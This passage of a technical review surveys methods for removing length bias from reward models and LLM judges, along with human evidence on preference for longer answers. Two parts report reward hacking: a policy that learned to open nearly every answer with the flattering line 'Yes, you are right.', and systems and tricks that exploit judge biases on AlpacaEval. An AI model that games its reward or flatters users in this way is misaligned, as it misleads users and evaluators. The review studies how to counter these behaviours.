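This loss constrains only the sum, so it doesn't settle which output does what. A second loss assigns the roles:

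length loss = |correlation of Q with token count| − correlation of L with token count

The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when L has a perfect linear correlation with token count and Q has none. ODIN computes it twice for each training batch, once over the chosen answers and once over the rejected ones. A third loss pushes the two layers' weights towards a right angle, so that they read different parts of the hidden state:

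orthogonality loss = |sum over the hidden state of (weight in Q × weight in L)|

total loss = preference loss + λ_L × (length loss on chosen + length loss on rejected) + λ_O × orthogonality loss

ODIN sets both λ_L and λ_O to 1. All-zero weights in Q's layer would satisfy the two extra losses, so ODIN rescales the weights to prevent this.

Suppose annotators preferred a 240-token answer to an 80-token one. The long answer gets 0.9 for quality and 0.9 for length, and the short one gets 1.2 and 0.3. The sums are 1.8 and 1.5, so the model gives the annotators' choice a probability of 0.57. A model with one output could reach that probability only by scoring the long answer higher. In ODIN the length output accounts for the choice, so the quality output can still score the short answer higher. After training, ODIN drops L, and the short answer then scores 1.2 against the long answer's 0.9.

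### How much length ODIN removed

The team trained Vicuna-7B on 22,065 comparisons from Open Assistant, the volunteer dataset that Nvidia had used before HelpSteer. The table reports correlation as Kendall's tau between score and length, and its last two columns split the test pairs by which answer people preferred.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
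|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. But when people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. That figure and the accuracies imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the model with one output.

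ODIN's length loss computes the correlation between reward and length across answers to different prompts, and never includes both answers from a pair in the same correlation. A judge can therefore have no correlation with length and still usually pick the longer answer to a given prompt, because differences between prompts can hide that preference, as in other pooled correlations.

The obvious alternative to ODIN is a plain length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token:

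reward = score − α × token count

Comparing ODIN fairly with the length penalty is difficult because GPT-4, which judged the policies, may favour long answers. The team therefore trained many policies with each method, varying the settings, and compared the best ones at each average length. The penalty improved on the ordinary reward model, but ODIN gave a larger improvement. This held for both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm.

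Eight college students compared answers from policies trained with ODIN and policies trained with a length penalty, matched at average lengths of roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred ODIN's policies at all three lengths, by a wider margin as answers got longer. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy replied in 18 tokens that the sum is 8, while the length-penalty policy used 69 tokens to make the same correction, repeat it and offer further help.

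### Token counts instead of verbosity ratings

ODIN uses token counts instead of human ratings of verbosity, so developers can apply it to any set of preference pairs. A program can count tokens exactly and at almost no cost, whereas HelpSteer2 needed at least three people to rate each answer.

HelpSteer's verbosity ratings are relative to the prompt, but the length count is the same whatever the prompt. The quality output can therefore still favor answers that are wordy for their prompts, as long as this preference doesn't make it correlate with raw length.

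The two approaches also differ in how they use the extra score. A multi-attribute model outputs a verbosity score, and someone has to choose its weight. ODIN in effect sets the weight of its length output to zero, so developers have no penalty to tune, but they also can't use a score to check whether an answer is too wordy for its prompt.

### Changing the training pairs

Singhal and colleagues had already tried adding mismatched pairs, which set an on-topic answer against an off-topic one. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, extended the idea with pairs in which neither answer fits the prompt. They took 700,000 preference pairs, in about 60% of which the preferred answer was longer. For each pair they drew two others at random, which supplied four answers to unrelated prompts. These are invented examples for the prompt "How do I boil an egg?":

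| First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred egg answer, 90 words | Rejected egg answer, 40 words | First wins, as in the original data |
| Rejected egg answer, 40 words | Answer about tax, 200 words | First wins |
| Answer about tax, 200 words | Answer about tyres, 30 words | Tie |

Each original pair yields eight new pairs like the second row and six like the third. The unrelated answers vary in length and format, so these features predict the winner less well than before. Many of the new pairs are too easy for a model to learn much from, so Liu and colleagues sampled half of them and kept those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. That left 2.4 million pairs, including the originals.

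The judge was a 9-billion-parameter model that reads both answers and gives the probability that the first is better. Its RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on Chat-Hard, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The team suggests that maths and coding depend less on surface features, and that checking answers against known solutions may work better for them.

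Policies trained on the judges' choices showed a larger difference. The length-controlled win rate below is how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's responses on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length.

| Judge used to label the pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

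Without the adjustment, RRM also won more often than the ordinary model, so its gain doesn't depend on the adjustment. The ties contributed little, since the adjusted win rate was still 51.7% without them.

Liu and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that training on the enlarged dataset removes any causal effect of features unrelated to the prompt. This result seems too strong to hold for a real model. The enlarged dataset still contains the original pairs, so a judge could learn to reject off-topic answers, score two off-topic answers as a tie, and still prefer the longer of two relevant ones. The shorter answers in the table are better evidence that the method works.

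Other data-based methods use a language model to write the extra answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates pairs that differ mainly in one relevant quality, and adds tied pairs to teach the model to ignore other features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrites rejected answers to show a bias such as length or vagueness, and trains the reward model to keep ranking them below the chosen ones. This brought the model's judgments closer to human labels, reducing calibration error by 22.8% for vagueness but only 3.4% for length.

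### Subtracting a curve after scoring

Retraining isn't possible when a developer has only a model's scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct such scores afterwards. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

score = true reward + bias(length)

To estimate the bias at a given length, their main method takes the answers closest to that length and fits a line to their scores, giving nearer answers more weight. It then refits the line with less weight on outliers. Repeating this along the whole range produces a smooth curve of score against length, and the method subtracts the curve from the scores. With invented numbers, the correction can reverse a verdict:

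| Answer | Characters | Score | Curve at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Long | 1,500 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

The long answer scores higher, but it is barely above average for its length.

The method needs no labels and no access to the reward model. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored answers are enough to estimate a useful curve. But it makes the strong assumption that answers of every length are, on average, equally good. The bias also has to change gradually with length, and there have to be enough answers at each length.

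Across 33 reward models, subtracting the curve raised RewardBench scores by an average of 2.93 points. Applying a fixed length penalty before subtracting the curve raised the average gain to 3.11 points. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. With a length penalty alone, the correlation was still 0.209, partly because the penalty made some models favour short answers.

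The accuracy gains are hard to interpret because RewardBench favours short answers. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 60% overall and 90% on Chat-Hard. A correction that makes a judge favour shorter answers can therefore raise its score without making it better at recognising quality.

Huang and colleagues' test on whole systems is more persuasive. They used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers, then compared the results with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers. Subtracting the curve generally brought the rankings closer to the human ones, and the rank correlation for FsfairX, the model underlying ArmoRM, reached 0.951. Telling a system to be brief or detailed also had less influence on the corrected judges.

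The curve has the same weakness as ODIN's length loss, because it pools answers to different prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the method cut the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. But within prompts, three of four current reward models had a stronger correlation than before, now favouring short answers.

### Penalties for curved relationships

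ODIN's length loss measures only a linear relationship. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes a method called FiMi-RM that also fits a curve, but uses it to retrain the reward model instead of subtracting it. The method has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up a length bias.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the reward model's score from length alone.
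3. Train the reward model further on the preference pairs, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the network's predictions.

loss in stage 3 = preference loss + |correlation of score with predicted score|

The shape of the bias can change during the last stage, so training alternates every eight steps between the reward model and the small network. In the team's fitted curve, scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in places fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would be too small for the first part of such a curve or too large for the rest.

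The paper also compares the method with ODIN and a length penalty, with these results for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. The last two columns describe policies trained on each judge's choices, with win rates against the policy before that training.

| Method | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Accuracy, all pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
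| Ordinary reward model | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 267 |
| Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 57.8% | 250 |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 58.0% | 214 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 59.5% | 189 |

ODIN's win rate is only slightly higher than the length penalty's, though the policy trained with ODIN produces shorter answers. FiMi-RM is almost equally accurate whichever answer people preferred. FiMi-RM's lead in win rate was larger with Qwen2.5-7B, where it reached 62.2%, compared with 58.9% for ODIN and 57.7% for the length penalty.

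A correlation also misses differences in spread. If short answers all score 2 while long ones score either 0 or 4, the averages match but the scores still depend on length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, address this by sorting answers into bins by length and penalising any difference between the distributions of scores in the bins:

total loss = preference loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of (difference between their score distributions)

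The method measures the difference between two distributions by their maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when they match. One version compares all answers together. The conditional version compares chosen answers with chosen ones and rejected with rejected, so it allows the chosen and rejected groups to differ from each other.

Wang and colleagues want a judge whose score would stay the same if only the length of an answer changed. Testing this directly would require versions of an answer that differ only in length, which they consider very hard to write, so they settle for scores that are statistically independent of length. They acknowledge that independence is necessary for such a judge but doesn't guarantee one. It may not even be necessary, depending on what else links length with quality. If harder questions get longer and better answers, a judge that ignores padding will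 still give different scores in different length bins.

In PPO experiments on length, policies trained with this penalty did better than policies trained with a length penalty. A larger λ also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. The team takes this as a sign of less bias, but a reward model that had started to penalise useful detail would also rank shorter answers higher.

The clearest figures are for flattery. In the training data, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs, and the rejected answer did in the other 20%. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in every one of 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty lowered this share to 62.6%, and its conditional version lowered it to 19.8%.

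### Changing neurons while the model scores

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes CIRM, a method that changes a reward model's internal activity as it scores an answer, without changing its trained weights. It targets length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the overlap between answer and prompt. CIRM first uses 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity at the last token correlates most strongly with each feature. It then fixes those neurons at their median values whenever the model scores an answer, so their activity no longer varies with the answer's length.

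A search over settings on the same 500 examples determined how many neurons to fix, which was 1.7% of those in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX. Most of the neurons that track the five features are in the early layers, which suggests that the models pick up surface features before they process much of the meaning.

The paper uses RM-Bench to compare CIRM against a length penalty and against Huang and colleagues' fitted curve. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the wrong answer is the more elaborate one.

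| Judge | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Fitted curve | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Fitted curve | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
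| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The fitted curve overcorrects FsfairX. Accuracy rises by 30 points on hard pairs and falls by 29 on easy ones, so the judge now favours plain answers and is no more accurate overall. With GRM, the same method almost closes the gap between easy and hard pairs.

The CIRM paper emphasises that its method avoids such trade-offs. This seems to be mainly because the method changes very little. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer was better, CIRM raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points for both models. When FsfairX labelled training data for a policy, it marked the longer answer as preferred in 63.2% of pairs without CIRM and 63.4% with it. For GRM the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

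Policies trained on CIRM's labels improved in most comparisons. With Llama 3 8B and FsfairX, the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5%, and the unadjusted rate from 49.7% to 51.2%. The fitted curve raised the length-controlled rate further, to 43.1%, but lowered the unadjusted rate to 47.1%. CIRM's gain can't come from much shorter answers, because the average length fell only from 2,368 to 2,345 characters. Some of the gain may come from the other four features.

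### When length is informative

Some long answers deserve a higher score because they contain more useful detail, and all six methods risk removing the credit for it. How much they could remove depends on each method's assumptions about length and quality.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Training on preference pairs and token counts | Quality has no linear relationship with token count |
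| RRM | Training on over three times as many pairs, with no new human labels | A preference that doesn't depend on the prompt is an artifact |
| Post-hoc calibration | Scores and lengths for at least a few hundred answers | Answers of every length are equally good on average |
| FiMi-RM | Training the reward model and a small network | Quality has no relationship with length, straight or curved |
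| Causal regularisation | Training with answers sorted by length | Good and bad answers are equally common at every length |
| CIRM | Access to the model's neurons and 500 examples | Neurons that follow length carry little else that matters |

RRM makes the weakest assumption about length. If the prompt calls for a detailed explanation, a preference for the longer answer depends on the prompt, so RRM doesn't treat it as an artifact.

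The *Bias Fitting* paper doubts that human preferences are independent of length, but it still defends FiMi-RM's lower accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won. It points out that a judge could get all of those pairs right by counting tokens, so the lower accuracy would show that the model relied less on length. That probably explains many of the additional errors, but preference labels can't show how many of the longer answers won because they were better.

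Wang and colleagues let the user decide whether length should count. In a footnote, they define the "true" causes of a preference as those the user believes to be true. Their method can make a judge insensitive to length, but it provides no evidence that length should be irrelevant.

Huang and colleagues give the most practical reply. They accept that their assumption fails for some sets of prompts, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer, and they add a constant γ to control the correction:

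corrected difference = original difference − γ × difference in the fitted curve

Setting γ to 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and setting it to 1 subtracts the full curve. The best value on RewardBench was 1.4, which penalises length, as expected when the shorter answer is usually right. Among policies trained with values from 0 to 1, the length-controlled win rate was highest at 1 in all four combinations of policy and reward model. Neither test shows which value suits ordinary users, since RewardBench favours short answers and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for length.

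A single γ also applies to every prompt, whether it asks for a yes-or-no answer or a full report. Bu and colleagues' 2025 method addresses this with a prompt analyser that adjusts the reward according to what the prompt asks for.

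## Length-controlled AlpacaEval, and whether people prefer longer answers

Much of the evidence for RRM, FiMi-RM and the other length corrections is a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which is itself corrected for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) introduced this metric to estimate how often a system would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The method removes the judge's measured preference for length. Whether that makes sense depends on why people, too, often prefer longer answers.

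### How the correction works

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. The system under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. The judge is also GPT-4 Turbo, a language model prompted to compare the two answers, rather than a reward model. It outputs the probability that the tested system's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The original AlpacaEval did not adjust for length because its developers had found that people had biases similar to the judge's. After it became a public leaderboard, they concluded that systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on human raters.

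The correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

P(system beats baseline) = logistic(system term + length term + prompt term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), is the one in the Bradley–Terry model. The terms are:

- system term = θ_m − θ_b, the difference in strength between the tested system m and the baseline b;
- length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences);
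- prompt term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ, where γ is the difficulty of the prompt and ψ is how strongly difficulty affects each system.

The tanh function keeps the scaled length difference between −1 and 1, so each extra word counts for less as the gap grows. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results.

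Suppose a system's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 0.8, and the other two terms are −0.40 and 0.10:

| | System | Length | Prompt | Sum | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | −0.40 | 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 58% |
| Length difference set to zero | −0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 43% |

The team estimates the difficulty of each prompt once, from all the systems on the leaderboard, and then fits the other coefficients separately for each system. This way, adding a new system doesn't change the existing results. Because φ is fitted to one system at a time, it reflects how the judge's verdicts on that system vary with the length of its answers. If a system writes more on the prompts where it has more to contribute, and wins there, the regression attributes some of those wins to length and removes them.

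Someone gaming the benchmark can exploit the same weakness. The team cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, with almost no effect on systems whose answers had not been manipulated.

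### What the correction changed

To see how easily systems could gain from wordiness, the team told them either to be concise or to answer with as much detail as possible. For four of the six systems, the table gives the win rate without such an instruction and the change in percentage points under each one:

| System | Raw win rate | Told to be concise | Told to be detailed | Length-controlled win rate | Told to be concise | Told to be detailed |
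|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | −27.1 | +14.3 | 50.0 | −8.1 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | −6.4 | +7.4 | 30.2 | −8.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | −6.5 | +8.7 | 25.3 | −7.1 | +5.0 |
| Mixtral | 18.3 | −4.6 | +6.3 | 23.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its raw win rate by 14.3 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 1.6. Length control reduced Claude 2.1's gain less, from 8.7 points to 5.0. Trying to give more detail may also produce better answers, so the remaining gains aren't necessarily bias.

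The correction also brought the ranking of 38 systems closer to Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, it suggests that GPT-4 favoured long answers more strongly than the Arena's voters did. The voters may also have favoured long answers, and the Arena did not yet adjust its ranking for this.

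Newer prompted judges also tend to favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models evaluate medical answers and compared each judge's rankings of answers to the same question, adjusting for which model wrote each answer. On one dataset, doubling the length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. On another, made up of conversations, the difference was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. These are associations, so some of the longer answers may have ranked higher because they included useful medical detail.

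### Applying it to a reward model's scores

Dubois and colleagues suggest using their method in reinforcement learning from human feedback but did not test it there. The method needs only a judge's verdicts, so with several changes it would work on a finished reward model, whereas ODIN requires training a new one.

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so each prompt needs a reference answer to compare with. Subtracting the reference answer's score also removes the arbitrary offset that Bradley–Terry training can add to every score for a prompt. The regression can then predict the difference directly, without the logistic function:

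score difference = system term + length term + prompt term + error

For a Bradley–Terry model, this difference is already the quantity inside the logistic function. For a multi-attribute model, it is in rating points, and a developer could fit a separate φ for each attribute to see whether predicted correctness rises with length as much as predicted helpfulness does. Correcting the verbosity score this way would make little sense, because that score is supposed to reflect wordiness.

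AlpacaEval also corrects only a system's average, while best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning need a corrected score for every answer. A developer would have to subtract the fitted length term from each score difference, which is close to what Huang and colleagues do with their curve. The tanh function is less flexible than that curve because it can only rise or only fall, so it could not reproduce the slight decline at long lengths that the FiMi-RM team found in some cases.

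Training a policy on the corrected scores changes its answers, so an estimate of φ from the original answers can become outdated. The policy may also learn exploits like the truncation trick.

### How much people favour longer answers

Four months after Dubois and colleagues' paper, Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that ran the site added four features to its Bradley–Terry regression: the length of the answer and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is a relative difference:

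(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised the features to make their coefficients comparable. The coefficient for length was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes against an otherwise equal answer.

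That modest advantage was enough to change the leaderboard rankings. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place down to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th down to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th. Controlling for length alone moved Opus only to 14th, so formatting accounted for more of its rise than length did. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

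LMSYS cautions that its analysis is observational. For example, an answer that shows its steps on a reasoning question may be both longer and more likely to be correct, and the regression would attribute part of the benefit of correctness to style.

Ratings from a more varied group of people show a clearer preference for length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people in 35 countries rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for the model, the position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. Length had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt. When both answers came from the same model, length's association was 1.84 points.

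Participants also described what they wanted in their own words. At least 24% asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point and 7% for a shorter one. The real shares are probably higher, because the program that searched the comments missed about four in five such requests. People who had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in later conversations. The preference for length is therefore partly personal, so a single correction can't fit everyone.

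Nvidia's human evaluation of Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct seems to support the opposite conclusion. Annotators compared its answers to 136 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's and judged length separately. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, this helped keep their personal preferences about verbosity out of the quality ratings.

| Annotators' opinion of the length | Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo |
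|---|---|---|
| Too short | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Just right | 79.41% | 74.02% |
| Too long | 20.10% | 25.74% |

Almost every complaint was that an answer was too long. The two results are compatible because the answers in PRISM had a median of only 57 words, while GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval average 364. People can want more than 57 words and still find several hundred too many, so a length correction estimated on short answers may not suit long ones.

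The size of the preference also varies between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly annotators favoured the more verbose answer, with zero meaning no preference, and found 0.34 for MultiPref, 0.26 for PRISM and 0.16 for Arena votes. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that length was more informative about preferences in data from the web than in data from paid annotators, but not enough to predict them on its own in either. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports that people chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs in the test data for FiMi-RM. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise describes the length bias in its human preference data as consistent but modest.

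*Peering Through Preferences* (2023), however, found no discernible difference in average length between the answers its annotators preferred and those they rejected. People's preference for longer answers evidently varies, so a developer couldn't measure it once and apply the same correction everywhere.

### Desirability and amount of information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to explain why length matters at all. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

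quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers whatever makes an answer acceptable regardless of its length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the team measures by its conditional entropy. Conditional entropy is lower for repetitive text than for varied text. On this account, length affects a verdict mainly because longer answers usually contain more information.

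The team tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Answers copied out three times were three times as long but contained no new information, and they won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, though their entropy was similar to that of ordinary answers. GPT-4's detailed answers, written with no instruction to make them worse, beat its ordinary answers, which beat its concise ones.

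GPT-4's win rate against its own standard answers rose with length, from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708, but fell to 67.0% at 913.

These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't judge answers by length alone, but the division explains less than it seems to. Entropy can't distinguish a useful fact from an irrelevant one, so relevance has to count as part of desirability. The formula then amounts to little more than the claim that judges like additional information when it is relevant. It also doesn't give the relative weight of the two parts, which a developer would need to decide how much to correct a score.

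Hu and colleagues' human study is more useful. Twenty-five researchers and technology professionals compared GPT-4's answers under three instructions with its standard answers. The table gives the win rates:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | GPT-4 judge, raw | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

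People chose the concise answers even less often than the uncorrected judge did, and the length correction moved the judge's win rates further from people's in every row. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate has inherent problems. This criticism is partly unfair, because the metric estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long, while the people compared answers of different lengths. But the results do mean that a length-controlled win rate does not predict which answer people would choose.

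Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and the judge compares each answer with a reference in the same range. With lengths matched this way, the judge's win rates were within about a point of the human ones. The judge's win rates were 28.4% for concise answers, 55.4% for detailed ones and 57.8% for detailed ones that were also meant to be relevant and logical. The regression had estimated 35.2%, 54.1% and 49.4%, so it was close for the detailed answers but off by seven or eight points for the other two types. The comparison is imperfect because a word limit can change a reference answer's quality as well as its length.

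The team also scored the concise, standard and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest, which Hu and colleagues describe as length bias. But people ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order. Higher scores for longer answers therefore don't show an error unless the scores rise faster than human ratings, or keep rising when the extra text is padding.

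### Useful detail or a misleading cue

One view is that length is a proxy for useful detail, so a judge that ignores it discards information about quality. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured what language models leave out when they shorten their answers for a user said to prefer brevity. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its median answer from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it mentioned fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro cut its median from 530 words to 152, and its share fell from 96% to 89%. Someone who preferred the longer answers would often have had a good reason, because the shorter ones left out more of these items.

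The same figures also limit that argument, because most of the deleted text was not critical. Gemini removed 82% of its words but only about a fifth of the critical items it had previously included. The models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones, so a short answer can keep much of what matters.

The opposing view is that length misleads raters, who can quickly see that an answer is thorough but need time and knowledge to check whether it is right. In PRISM, people perceived longer answers as slightly more "factual and informative". Chen and colleagues did not check the facts, and the phrase combines two qualities, so the longer answers may have been more informative without being more accurate. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) provides stronger evidence. In its pairwise comparisons of clinical answers, the preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively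 associated with ratings of the qualities that matter for safety.

This may affect expert raters too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers compare answers to legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality, and the better answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers preferred the better answer 66.9% of the time and took a median of just under two minutes per comparison.

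The team then reversed the difference in length by keeping each excellent answer and having the model write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, and their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To estimate the contribution of length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. With Q for the effect of quality and L for the effect of length, in percentage points:

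before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 44% to 94%. The estimate also assumes that nothing else changes, which is doubtful because a model that writes twice as much may cover more legal issues. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the result can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for the additional content.

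### Evidence that would separate them

For a given task, researchers would have to vary length and content independently. Experts could first list the points that a good answer should cover, before seeing any of the answers. The researchers could then write versions that cover more or fewer of those points in more or fewer words. The two explanations predict different choices:

| Comparison | If raters value detail | If length misleads raters |
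|---|---|---|
| The same six points in 150 or 300 words | No preference, or the shorter answer | The longer answer |
| Six points or three, both in 200 words | Six points | No clear preference |
| Six points in 150 words or three in 300 | Six points | Three points |

Both explanations can be partly true, and the size of each preference would show how much each explains. *Peering Through Preferences* describes an early test of prompted judges that resembles the first row. The test put a reworded copy of a list in front of the original, which added words but no information. Such a test can show whether a judge favours padding, but not whether it also recognises useful detail.

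The lawyers' comparisons could provide some of the missing evidence without new answers. Experts could count the relevant points in the original and lengthened versions of each weaker answer. If the lawyers switched to the longer version just as often when it added no relevant points, length itself would be the likely cause. If they switched mainly when it added some, their preference would look reasonable.

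For advice that people act on, another test is to give readers short or long answers at random and compare the decisions they make. If readers of the longer answers make better decisions, the preference for length is justified on that task, at least up to the lengths tested. If they decide no better but still rate the longer answers higher, a judge trained to reproduce their ratings will also overrate longer answers.
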